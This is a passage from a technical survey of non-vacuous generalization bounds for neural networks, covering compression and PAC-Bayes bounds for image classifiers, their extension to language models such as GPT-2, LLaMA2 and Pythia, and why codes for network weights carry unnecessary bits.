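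Zhou and colleagues tested the connection between compressibility and generalization by randomizing different fractions of the labels of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. A 56-layer network fitted every data set perfectly. Pruning half of its weights caused almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With heavier pruning, training accuracy fell faster when more labels were random. Being able to prune half of a network's weights is therefore poor evidence that the network generalizes.

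### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) obtained bounds without compressing the network or splitting the sample. They trained the center of a Gaussian prior on the full sample with DP-SGD, a differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. As with other differentially private priors, the bound needs an extra term.

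On MNIST, the bound for a network with 1.2 million weights was 23.3%, compared with 32.5% for a Gaussian prior fixed in advance. The lowest CIFAR-10 bound in these experiments was 71.6%, for a network with only 9,946 weights. For a network with 13.2 million weights, the bound was 75.7%, while the fixed Gaussian prior gave a vacuous bound. DP-SGD adds noise that makes learning harder, and the networks it produced on CIFAR-10 still misclassified 70% to 78% of the training images.

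These bounds can be compared directly with the earlier ones because none of them leaves out what the prior learned from the sample:

| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | 21.7% | 89.9% | none |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Lampert and colleagues, 2026 | 23.3% | 71.6% | none |

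The 2022 compression bounds are still the tightest of these. The newer method is useful because it gives non-vacuous bounds for large networks whose weights can all vary freely.

A compression bound applies to the network decoded from the compressed file, which is usually less accurate than the uncompressed network people want to use. *Bound to Disagree* extends the guarantee from a compressed network h to an uncompressed network f. The error of f is at most the error of h plus the rate at which their predictions differ. Estimating that rate requires only unlabelled images not used in training.

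The bounds for the compressed networks were 2.45% on MNIST, with a 0.04 KB file, and 20.15% on CIFAR-10, with a 0.03 KB file. These results don't belong in the table above because the file sizes exclude earlier training on 20% of the MNIST training data and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training data. On CIFAR-10, the training encoded in the file improved the network only marginally, if at all.

For the uncompressed networks, the bounds rose to 3.45% and 35.06%. The uncompressed CIFAR-10 network got a weaker guarantee than the compressed one, even though its test error was lower (5.84% compared with 14.95%). The method has to treat every disagreement between the two networks as a possible error by the uncompressed network, even when only the compressed network is wrong.

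Even so, 35.06% is far better than the alternatives for unmodified networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error by dividing the input space into regions. In the comparison in *Bound to Disagree*, this method gave bounds of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10. A bound based on the size of the weights gave about 300 million percent on MNIST.

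## Extending the bound to language models

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The bound used for image classifiers doesn't apply directly to language models because their usual loss has no upper limit and the tokens of a text depend on one another. The models also have so many weights that even a few bits per weight make a very long file.

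### A loss without an upper limit

A language model's loss on a token is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 30 bits when p is one in a billion, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the range Δ in Hoeffding's bound is infinite. Counting how often the model's first choice is wrong avoids this problem, because that loss is always 0 or 1, but it ignores most of the information in the model's predicted probabilities.

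In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues solve this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's output with the uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p_h = (1 − α)·p + α/V

The smoothed probability is never below α/V, so the loss is never above log₂(V/α). It is smallest when p = 1, where it equals −log₂(1 − α + α/V). Subtracting the smallest loss from the largest gives the range:

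Δ = log₂(V/α) + log₂(1 − α + α/V) = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

A larger α narrows the range but makes the predictions worse, by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits per token. The best compromise depends on the square root that multiplies Δ in the bound, √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ), called the root term below. For GPT-2, a language model with V = 50,257, the total penalty in bits per token is at most:

| α | Range Δ | Added loss, at most | Total if the root term is 0.06 | Total if the root term is 0.20 |
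|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.6 | 0.001 | 1.54 | 5.12 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 4.46 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 3.91 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 0.42 | 1.45 | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 4.12 |

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best α is almost equal to the root term, so a long file needs heavy smoothing. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α after training, and recording the chosen value adds 3 bits to the file.

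The guarantee then applies to the smoothed model. With α = 0.1, about one in ten tokens generated from that model would be completely random.

### Whole documents as data points

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, but the tokens in a document depend on each other. For example, the token after "the United States of" is nearly always "America". Lotfi and colleagues therefore count each document as one data point. A document's loss is its average number of bits per token, which lies in the same range Δ as the loss on a single token.

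The drawback is that n, now the number of documents, is much smaller. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used here, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. At that sample size, a file of 173,000 bits, enough to store 50,000 trained numbers with 11 possible values each, gives a root term of 0.087. Multiplying this by a range of 19 bits gives 1.6 bits per token.

They also tried chunks of 1,024 tokens, the longest text the model can read at once. Neighbouring chunks often come from the same document, so they are not independent samples of new text. Drawing chunks at random from a fixed collection makes them independent, but the guarantee then covers only the other chunks in that collection. The bound was 12.09 bits per token, almost the same as the 12.12 for documents.

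### Evaluating the loss on a subsample

The bound contains the loss on all n data points, which is expensive to compute for a large model. Lotfi and colleagues estimate that their method cuts the work on OpenWebText from three days on eight graphics processors to 45 minutes on one. They evaluate the model on m randomly chosen documents and apply Hoeffding's inequality a second time, which gives

R(h) ≤ loss on the subsample + Δ·√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ₁) / 2n ) + Δ·√( ln(1/δ₂) / 2m )

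where δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. The last term has no code length in it, because training is over before anyone draws the subsample. With m = 10,000, δ₂ close to 0.05 and Δ = 19, it adds 0.23 bits. Nearly all of δ should go to δ₂. Lowering δ₁ to a thousandth of δ adds only 7 nats to a code length of more than 100,000.

The last term is valid for a model chosen without looking at the subsample. Lotfi and colleagues picked α by computing the bound on that subsample for each value, and they may have picked the other settings the same way. Covering all 576 combinations of settings would add ln 576 to ln(1/δ₂) and raise the bound by about 0.2 bits. Their main results would still hold, but the increase would matter for a bound close to the level of random guessing.

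### Tokens as data points

A token-level bound uses all 9 billion tokens. The idea is that although tokens depend on the past, the surprise in each one does not have a predictable direction. For a fixed model h, let

Zᵢ = (expected loss on token i, given the text before it) − (actual loss on token i)

The expectation is over the tokens the source might have produced at that point. Zᵢ is zero on average, whatever came before. The running total of such terms is called a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where past results don't change the average outcome of the next round.

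Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales. If the loss on token i lies in a range of width Δᵢ, then

Pr[ average of Zᵢ ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2nt² / Δ̂² )

where Δ̂² is the average of the Δᵢ². Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues use this in place of Hoeffding's inequality and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

average expected loss ≤ R̂(h) + Δ̂·√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

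Since each token can have its own range, it can also have its own α. A small added output layer, trained to minimize the bound, chooses α from the preceding text. This lowered the bound noticeably compared with using one α for all tokens.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues joined the documents into one long sequence with end-of-text markers and prevented the model from using tokens from before the latest marker. The model's predictions then depend only on the current document, just as the next token from the source does.

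### What the token-level bound covers

The left-hand side of this bound measures the model's loss on fresh next tokens that follow contexts already in the training text, not its expected loss on new documents. To compute it, one would take the text before each position in the training text, sample one fresh token from the source to follow it, and score the model on that token.

A training document might contain a phone number. Given the document so far and the first half of the number, the source would almost always produce the same second half again. A model that has memorized the number therefore also does well on the fresh tokens, although memorizing it doesn't help with a new document that has a different number. If every context determined its next token, the left-hand side would equal the training loss for every model, and the bound would guarantee nothing beyond that loss.

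Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that real text is far from this extreme. They used LLaMA2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, to approximate the source of the text, and measured how spread out the next-token distribution is after training contexts. The spread was large for many tokens, especially near the start of a text, and it remained about as large at position 768 as at position 128. Repeating the exact training token would often be the wrong prediction for these tokens, so a low loss on them requires some generalization.

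They also estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models of four sizes and compared it with published results on other tasks. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This is weak evidence because, with only four models, almost any two quantities that improve steadily with size would correlate strongly.

Known contexts are what matter in some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from an existing sequence of amino acids and look for promising changes. For models trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues obtained bounds of 1.62 bits per token with 94 million weights and 2.41 with 377 million, compared with 4.86 for guessing. The larger model predicted held-out sequences slightly better, so its bound is looser mainly because its file is longer.

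### SubLoRA and GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Storing them at 3.5 bits each would take about 430 million bits, or 54 for every document in OpenWebText. The square-root term would then be above 4, and no choice of α could make the bound nonvacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA, the combination of LoRA's thin matrices with a random subspace, for document-level bounds. It builds the network from a list w of d trained numbers in three steps:

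1. Multiply w by a random matrix P to get a longer list.
2. Cut that list into pairs of thin matrices, one pair for each weight matrix that training is allowed to change.
3. Multiply the two matrices in each pair and add the product to the random starting weights.

Step 3 multiplies two quantities that both depend on w, so the networks SubLoRA can reach form a curved set instead of the flat subspace used for image classifiers. As before, the file contains w, quantized and arithmetic-coded.

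Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch in this way and compared SubLoRA with its two ingredients. Validation loss is the loss on held-out text:

| Method | Bound, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token | Bound on first-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
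| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

The SubLoRA result was the first non-vacuous bound for a pretrained language model, but the model it covers is very poor. Its loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 1,480 tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model's 4.35 bits. The SubLoRA model generates strings of common words without grammar.

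The bound depends on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became looser and the one on top-1 error became vacuous. Scrambling pixels has a similar effect on the bound for a convolutional network.

They also report that larger models get better bounds, but their results don't establish a trend. For five sizes from 124 million to 849 million weights, the bounds were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits, and these differences are too small and irregular. The bounds on first-choice error have no clear trend either. The search over settings was most thorough for the smallest model, which may have hidden an advantage of size. The results do show that a model can have nearly seven times as many weights without a looser bound if the file describes only w.

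The result is clearer for fine-tuning. Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to train GPT-2 on a data set of question pairs, where the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. The error bound was 35.27% when they started from pretrained weights and a vacuous 71.72% when they started from random weights. As with image classifiers, the first bound doesn't count the bits that pretraining put into the weights.

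### Longer files for larger samples

Using 9 billion tokens instead of 8 million documents as the sample size divides the root term by more than 30 for the same file. SubLoRA's bound fell from 12.12 to 10.49 bits, and most of what remained was training loss. At that point, a longer file can lower the bound if it fits the text better.

Monarch matrices are one way to reduce the number of parameters in a language model. They replace a large weight matrix with two block-diagonal matrices, which are zero outside small square blocks along the diagonal, and a fixed shuffle between them. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, each factor can have 32 blocks of 32 by 32, which gives 65,536 parameters in total, a sixteenth of the original number. The shuffle sends the outputs of each block in the first factor to all the blocks of the second, so every output can still depend on every input.

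Post-training quantization is simpler, since it takes a finished model and rounds its weights. These are the token-level bounds for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText:

| Compression | Bound, bits per token | Bound on first-choice error |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, original version | 10.49 | 90.44% |
| Kronecker products | 8.03 | 80.80% |
| Thin matrices (LoRA), improved version | 7.85 | 78.15% |
| Monarch matrices | 7.65 | 75.87% |
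| Post-training quantization only | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

The last method gives the best bound. The quantized model also writes grammatical English, so the guarantee covers a model somebody might use. The advantage disappears for larger models on the same data, where the bound rises to 8.50 bits for GPT-2 with 355 million weights and 10.47 bits with 774 million.

To find out what a bound of 7.6 bits requires, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the previous few tokens. They limited GPT-2 to the same number of visible tokens:

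| Visible tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, bound in bits | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Markov chain, bound in bits | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | none |

A Markov chain that uses a longer context has to store many more counts, so its file soon becomes too long. GPT-2 does much better with two or more visible tokens, which rules out simple word statistics as an explanation of its bound. But increasing the context from 4 visible tokens to 1,024 improves the bound by only 0.3 bits, so the bound is little evidence that the model uses long contexts well.

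### LLaMA2 at two bits per weight

For LLaMA2, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used public versions that other researchers had quantized with QuIP#. Its predecessor, QuIP, chooses the rounding that least changes each layer's outputs on typical inputs, because changes in the outputs matter more than how far each weight moves. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights by random rotations so that no single weight is extreme. QuIP# speeds up the rotations and rounds weights in groups.

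The data were the 1.2 trillion tokens used to train Amber, an openly documented language model. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 was trained on, but the bound doesn't require that information, because it holds for every model at once. The bounds in bits per token were:

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
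| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary gives a loss of 14.97 bits, so all nine bounds are non-vacuous. The paper's main text gives a bound of 6.39 for the 70B model at 2 bits. That figure and the error rates beside it match the chat version in the paper's full list of results, which gives 6.14 for the base model, so the main text probably contains the wrong row.

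Either way, the largest model has the worst bound, and the file length explains why. At 2 bits per weight, the 7B model takes 14 billion bits and the 70B model 140 billion. The root terms are

√( 14 billion × 0.693 / 2.4 trillion ) = 0.06 and √( 140 billion × 0.693 / 2.4 trillion ) = 0.20

With the best α for each, the range is about 19 bits for the 7B model and 17 for the 70B model. Including the loss from smoothing, the penalties are at most about 1.3 and 3.7 bits per token. The penalties differ by 2.4 bits but the bounds by only 1.9, so the 70B model must have the lower training loss, by roughly half a bit. This is far too little to offset the penalty from its larger file. The 70B model would need ten times as much text to match the 7B model's root term.

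Chat versions, fine-tuned for dialogue, also have worse bounds, for example 4.54 instead of 4.28 for the 7B model at 2 bits. The difference must come almost entirely from a higher loss on the Amber text, because a chat model has as many weights as its base model and so a file of nearly the same length. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning hurts generalization on next-token prediction, but one can see the higher loss without computing a bound.

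### A bound that uses the variation of the loss

Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's, uses only the range of the loss. For a smoothed language model that range is 17 to 20 bits, although the loss on most tokens is only a few bits. Freedman's inequality for martingales uses the variance instead, but the true variance depends on the unknown source. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that uses only measurable quantities.

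Their substitute for the unknown average loss at each position is the loss that the model itself expects, computed from its own probabilities before it sees the token. Working in nats from here on, let

Aᵢ = (loss the model expects on token i − actual loss on token i) / Δ

Smoothing ensures that Aᵢ stays above −1. The proof uses the function v(x) = x − ln(1 + x), because exp(x − v(x)) equals 1 + x, whose average is easy to compute.

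For a number s between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, start a product at 1. For each token, multiply it by

exp( s·Zᵢ/Δ − v(s·Aᵢ) )

where Zᵢ is again the expected loss under the source minus the actual loss. Given the past, this factor is at most 1 on average. The product therefore behaves like a gambler's capital in a game that is never favourable, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms, allowing for every model h and trying all values of s in a finite set K gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

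average expected loss − R̂(h) ≤ (Δ/s)·( C + average of v(s·Aᵢ) )

C = ( L(h)·ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) ) / n

C is essentially the file length per training token, in nats. Finzi and colleagues write the right-hand side as ΔC + Σ√C, where Δ is the range of the loss, and Σ measures the loss's variation and includes everything except the leading term. The range multiplies √(C/2) in Azuma's bound but C here, and C is smaller than √(C/2) whenever C is below 1/2. If C is tiny, the best s is small too, and the gap again shrinks like √C, but in proportion to the spread of the loss instead of its full range.

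They also choose α by a formula, approximately C/(1 + C). It depends only on the file length, which is known in advance if every weight gets b bits, so α adds nothing to the file. For a model with N weights, trained loss R̂(h) and loss R̂_q after quantization, the final bound is

R ≤ R̂(h) + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + ( R̂_q − R̂(h) )

where R is the expected loss of the quantized and smoothed model on fresh next tokens, and L(h) in C is N·b bits.

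Finzi and colleagues give a worked example with V = 50,000, b = 3 and 20 training tokens per weight. This ratio is roughly compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. C is then about 1/9:

| Term | Source of the penalty | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | File length, multiplied by the loss of guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
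| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| R̂_q − R̂(h) | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound would be about 3.8 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for guessing. For the same file, Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 3.0 nats before rounding, compared with 1.7 here.

Two of the entries are rough. The value Σ = 0.1 is lower than any of the paper's measurements, which level off at 0.27 for large models, but correcting it adds less than 0.1 nats. The value √(2C) is an upper limit on the smoothing term, and using the exact expression from the paper's proof, (1 + C)·ln(1 + C) − C·ln C, lowers the term from 0.47 to 0.36.

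### The Pythia results

Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published the training text and many intermediate versions of each model, so Finzi and colleagues could pick versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight. For the two smallest models, they interpolated between saved versions. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard quantization method, and left out the 12-billion-weight model because it failed to quantize properly.

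The bound improved steadily with model size and stayed well below the loss from guessing. This differs from the LLaMA2 results because the amount of text grew with the model. A model with ten times the weights has a file ten times as long, but it is also trained on ten times as many data points, so C stays constant.

Most of the improvement nevertheless comes from the lower training loss of larger models. With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is 0.139 at every size, so the two largest penalties, C·ln V and √(2C), always add up to about 2.0 nats. Only the other two penalties shrink. Finzi and colleagues fit the variation with Σ = 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54), which makes Σ√C fall from 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 at 7 billion. The other penalty, the rounding loss, also fell by a fraction of a nat.

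The title's claim that such models "provably generalize better with scale" is therefore correct for the bound, but the guaranteed gap would level off near 2 nats at a fixed number of bits per weight. The gap would approach zero only if the file grew more slowly than the number of weights. *Requential Coding* reports such a file, obtained by encoding the training run instead of the weights.

Finzi and colleagues also point out that low loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of the text a model generates. None of the bounds so far covers generated text.

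### Scoring complete answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a model's complete answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote, and the model learns from the score. Each data point is a prompt, and the score is 0 or 1, so the bound needs neither smoothing nor martingales.

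The difficulty is that the model picks its tokens at random, so even a fixed model can get the same prompt right once and wrong the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat this randomness as part of the data. At each step, they add a random number to the logarithm of every token's probability and take the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The random numbers don't depend on the model, and once they are fixed, the prompt and the model determine the answer, so the usual proof applies.

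The decoder contains the starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, so the file describes only the update. A "teacher" was first trained in the ordinary way, with a large update. A "student" was then trained to imitate the teacher's token probabilities while changing very few numbers, which were rounded to five levels. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the final student. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds that were 15% worse on average.

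The four data sets had between about 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds, which here are lower limits on accuracy, were 6% to 11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9% to 51% above the original Qwen model's. On the three smaller data sets, the file length accounted for 7% to 8%, which corresponds to a file of several thousand bits. Estimating accuracy from a subsample of 4,096 prompts accounted for another 2 percentage points.

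These guarantees are much tighter than those for next-token prediction, but the file describes far less of what the model has learned. Part of the gain over the original model may come from learning the required answer format. For example, the checker for general knowledge rejects a correct answer that is not inside a box. The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the prompts. The data sets include public collections such as MMLU, whose exam questions had been online for years before Qwen3.5 appeared, so its developers may well have trained it on some of this data.

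## Why codes for the weights are longer than they need to be

A generalization bound concerns only a network's predictions, but a code for its weights also records details that don't affect them. LLaMA2-70B fitted the text slightly better than LLaMA2-7B but had a worse bound because its file was longer. Some of the unnecessary bits in such files are easy to count.

### The order of the hidden units

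Hidden units are the intermediate values that a layer computes. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer with 512 units has 512! orderings (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 512). An ordinary code has a separate codeword for each, so it wastes log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits, on specifying the order. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) notes that this symmetry is independent of the data, so a larger sample doesn't remove it.

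In a 512 by 512 weight matrix stored at 4 bits per weight, the ordering of the units accounts for less than 0.4% of the 1,048,576 bits. The share is larger when each unit has few weights. The student network of Araya and colleagues, with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, would take 4,800 bits at 4 bits per weight, and the ordering would account for 525 of them, or 11%.

We can subtract the bits that encode the order of the units from the bound without changing the file. All orderings have the same risk, so we can treat them as a single hypothesis in the proof and add up their prior probabilities. If the code gives every ordering the same length, the total is 512!·P(h), which lowers log₂ 1/P(h) by 3,875 bits. If some units are identical, there are fewer distinct orderings and the reduction is smaller. With a random subspace there is usually nothing to subtract, because reordering the units almost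 always produces a network outside the subspace, and such networks have no codeword.

Some networks also have rotational symmetries, which waste more bits. SliceGPT is a method for pruning transformers, the standard architecture for language models. After pruning, each block of layers has two rotations that can change the weights but not the output. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) estimates that these rotations waste about 10% of a block's bits. Its method saved 3% to 5% on complete models, which also include large input and output matrices without this redundancy.

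Ordinary transformers don't allow these separate rotations, because skip connections carry each block's input past the block unchanged. SliceGPT allows them by adding two matrices per block, but the saving is only about half the size of those matrices.

### Getting bits back

When several networks predict equally well, a code that specifies one of them wastes bits on the choice. Bits-back coding recovers those bits by using the choice to send other data. If eight networks predict equally well and each has a 10-bit codeword, Alice can send Bob any one of them. She uses the first three bits of an unrelated message to choose the network, then sends its codeword. Bob decodes the network, works out which of the eight it is, and so learns the three message bits. Alice sent 10 bits and Bob recovered three bits of the message, so the network itself used only 7.

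In general, Alice chooses a network g from a distribution Q over acceptable networks. Choosing it uses up H(Q) bits of the other message on average, where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Writing it down with a code built for P takes H(Q,P) bits on average, the cross-entropy. The net cost is

H(Q,P) − H(Q) = sum over g of Q(g)·[ log₂ 1/P(g) − log₂ 1/Q(g) ] = KL(Q‖P)

Bob can return the bits only if he can reconstruct Alice's choice. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) stresses this condition and traces the argument to Hinton and van Camp. In their setting, Bob first decodes the network and the training labels, then repeats Alice's training to find Q.

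A PAC-Bayes bound contains KL(Q‖P) directly, so it includes the saving without requiring a message to be sent, but its guarantee covers a network drawn at random from Q. If the networks under Q differ only in the order of their hidden units, the random draw makes no difference because they all compute the same function.

### Precision and flat minima

Storing weights more precisely than the predictions require can waste far more bits than the ordering of the units. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network tolerates variations of about s around 0, Q can be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The net cost in nats is then

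KL(Q‖P) = ½·( s² − 1 − ln s² )

The table gives the cost in bits when the weight is a multiple of 2^(−16):

| s | Bits to write the weight, H(Q,P) | Bits returned, H(Q) | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 5.9 |

A finer grid increases the bits written and the bits returned by the same amount, so the net code length stays the same. Each halving of s adds about one bit per weight. For a million such weights, the looser tolerance saves 3.3 million bits, compared with the few thousand saved by reordering a layer.

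A minimum of the training loss is flat if the weights can move some distance from it without raising the loss much. Flat minima therefore allow a wide Q and a short description of the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this idea in 1997 to measure the complexity of trained networks.

The traditional theory measures flatness by the curvature of the loss and assumes that different weights always give different predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, drop this assumption, which is false for neural networks. Their code gives a predictor a codeword of length

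log₂( volume of all allowed weights / volume of weights with nearly the same predictions )

The tolerance for "nearly the same" shrinks like 1/n, since n examples can't justify finer distinctions.

A model with only two weights, a and b, both between −1 and 1, shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the loss above its minimum is one of the expressions below and the tolerance is 1/n. The code lengths are:

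| Loss above the minimum | Bits at n = 1 million | Bits at n = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 20.3 | 40.2 |
| 100a² + b² (steeper in one direction) | 23.6 | 43.5 |
| a² (b has no effect) | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| a²b² (only the product matters) | 7.0 | 16.0 |

Making the minimum 100 times steeper in one direction lengthens the code by 3.3 bits at any sample size. A weight with no effect shortens it by about 10 bits at a million examples and 20 at a trillion. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the leading term of the code's overhead is λ·log n, where n is the number of examples and λ is the "learning coefficient". In a traditional model without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights. Here, λ is 1 for the two losses that depend on both weights separately and ½ for the other two.

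They also compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with larger estimates were generally less compressible, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports volume as a measure of complexity, but it doesn't give a tighter bound. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the source exactly, and a bound needs a certified code length, but these experiments provide only an estimate.

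### Subtracting the unused precision

Zhou and colleagues got a certified saving from a network's tolerance to noise. They describe a network's complexity as "compressed size − remaining structure". In their MNIST network, they added random noise to every weight that survived pruning. The noise had a standard deviation equal to 5% of the range of weights in the same filter. Accuracy hardly changed, which means that much of the stored precision was unnecessary.

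The prior is a mixture with one normal distribution centred on each network that the code can describe. Each weight left after pruning has an index of fixed length (4 bits for 16 levels), so every combination of indices has the same prior probability, given the positions of the weights and the codebook. The mixture therefore splits into one factor per weight, and a computer can find the KL divergence by adding up one-dimensional integrals. The saving for each weight is roughly the number of bits needed to choose among the levels that the noise makes hard to tell apart.

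On MNIST, the correction removed 1.88 KiB from an 8.1 KiB file. About 6,500 weights had survived pruning, so it saved about 2.4 of the 4 bits per surviving weight. At zero training error, the kl form of the bound would fall from 54% to 45%. Most of the file records which weights survived, and the correction doesn't shorten that part.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) couldn't apply this correction to their own files because arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for common levels. Different combinations of indices therefore no longer have the same prior probability, and the mixture can't be split into factors. They accepted this limitation because variable-length coding already saved many bits.

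The obstacle seems to be removable, though. Their file also stores the frequencies p₁ to p_k of the k levels. Once the decoder has these, the prior probability of a combination is a product of frequencies, one for each trained number. A mixture weighted by these products splits into factors again:

sum over all combinations = product over the d numbers of ( p₁·Normal(c₁) + … + p_k·Normal(c_k) )

Here Normal(c) is a normal distribution centred on level c. The saving might be small, because rounding to seven levels has already removed much of the unnecessary precision.

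### Variational codes compress poorly

A more direct approach is to train the distribution Q itself. A variational code does this by minimizing KL(Q‖P) plus the expected number of bits for the labels, usually with a normal distribution for each weight. Training should therefore determine how precisely each weight needs to be stored.

Blier and Ollivier found that it does this badly. They compared it with a prequential code, which sends the labels in batches and compresses each with a network trained on the earlier ones. These lengths include both the network and the labels:

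| Code | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Variational | 22,200 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

(The paper's text gives 24,100 bits for the variational code on MNIST, and its accuracies also differ from those in the table.) The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the best one reached 66.5% test accuracy according to the table, compared with 93.3% for the prequential code's network.

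The variational code distinguishes learning from memorizing. For a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, information in the weights made up about half of the code length. When Blier and Ollivier replaced the labels with random ones, that information fell to zero and the total code length approached that of a plain list of the labels.

The cause of the inefficiency is unclear. Changing the prior made little difference. Training may not have found the best Q, or independent normal distributions may be too simple to describe the set of good networks. Even the exact Bayesian code, which averages over all weights, might be longer than the prequential one.

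Treating weights as independent can double the length of their code. Suppose only the sum of two weights matters, and it needs a standard deviation of 0.01. If the weights are independent under Q, both must be precise, and the code takes 12.8 bits under a standard normal prior. If they are correlated so that one rises as the other falls, the code takes 6.4 bits. Large networks may contain many such compensating changes.

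Codes may also be too long because Q normally covers only one of the many equivalent orderings of the hidden units. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) shows that this biases the learned distribution and worsens predictions. Making Q cover all orderings equally improved both the predictions and the variational objective.

However, if P is the same for all orderings, spreading Q over C of them lowers the KL divergence by at most log₂ C bits and leaves the expected loss unchanged. For the usual LeNet-5 layer widths of 6, 16, 120 and 84, this limit is about 1,130 bits, while the gap between the two codes on MNIST is about 18,000 bits. Symmetry alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

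### More weights make longer files

Even without excess precision, a code that stores something for every weight grows with the network. *Requential Coding* gives the example of a network with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. Its weights are generally neither sparse nor low-rank, so pruning and low-rank methods don't shorten the code much. But a decoder with the seed and the training program could rebuild the weights from those data points. Ten CIFAR-10 images take about 246,000 bits uncompressed, while a billion weights take a billion bits even at one bit each.

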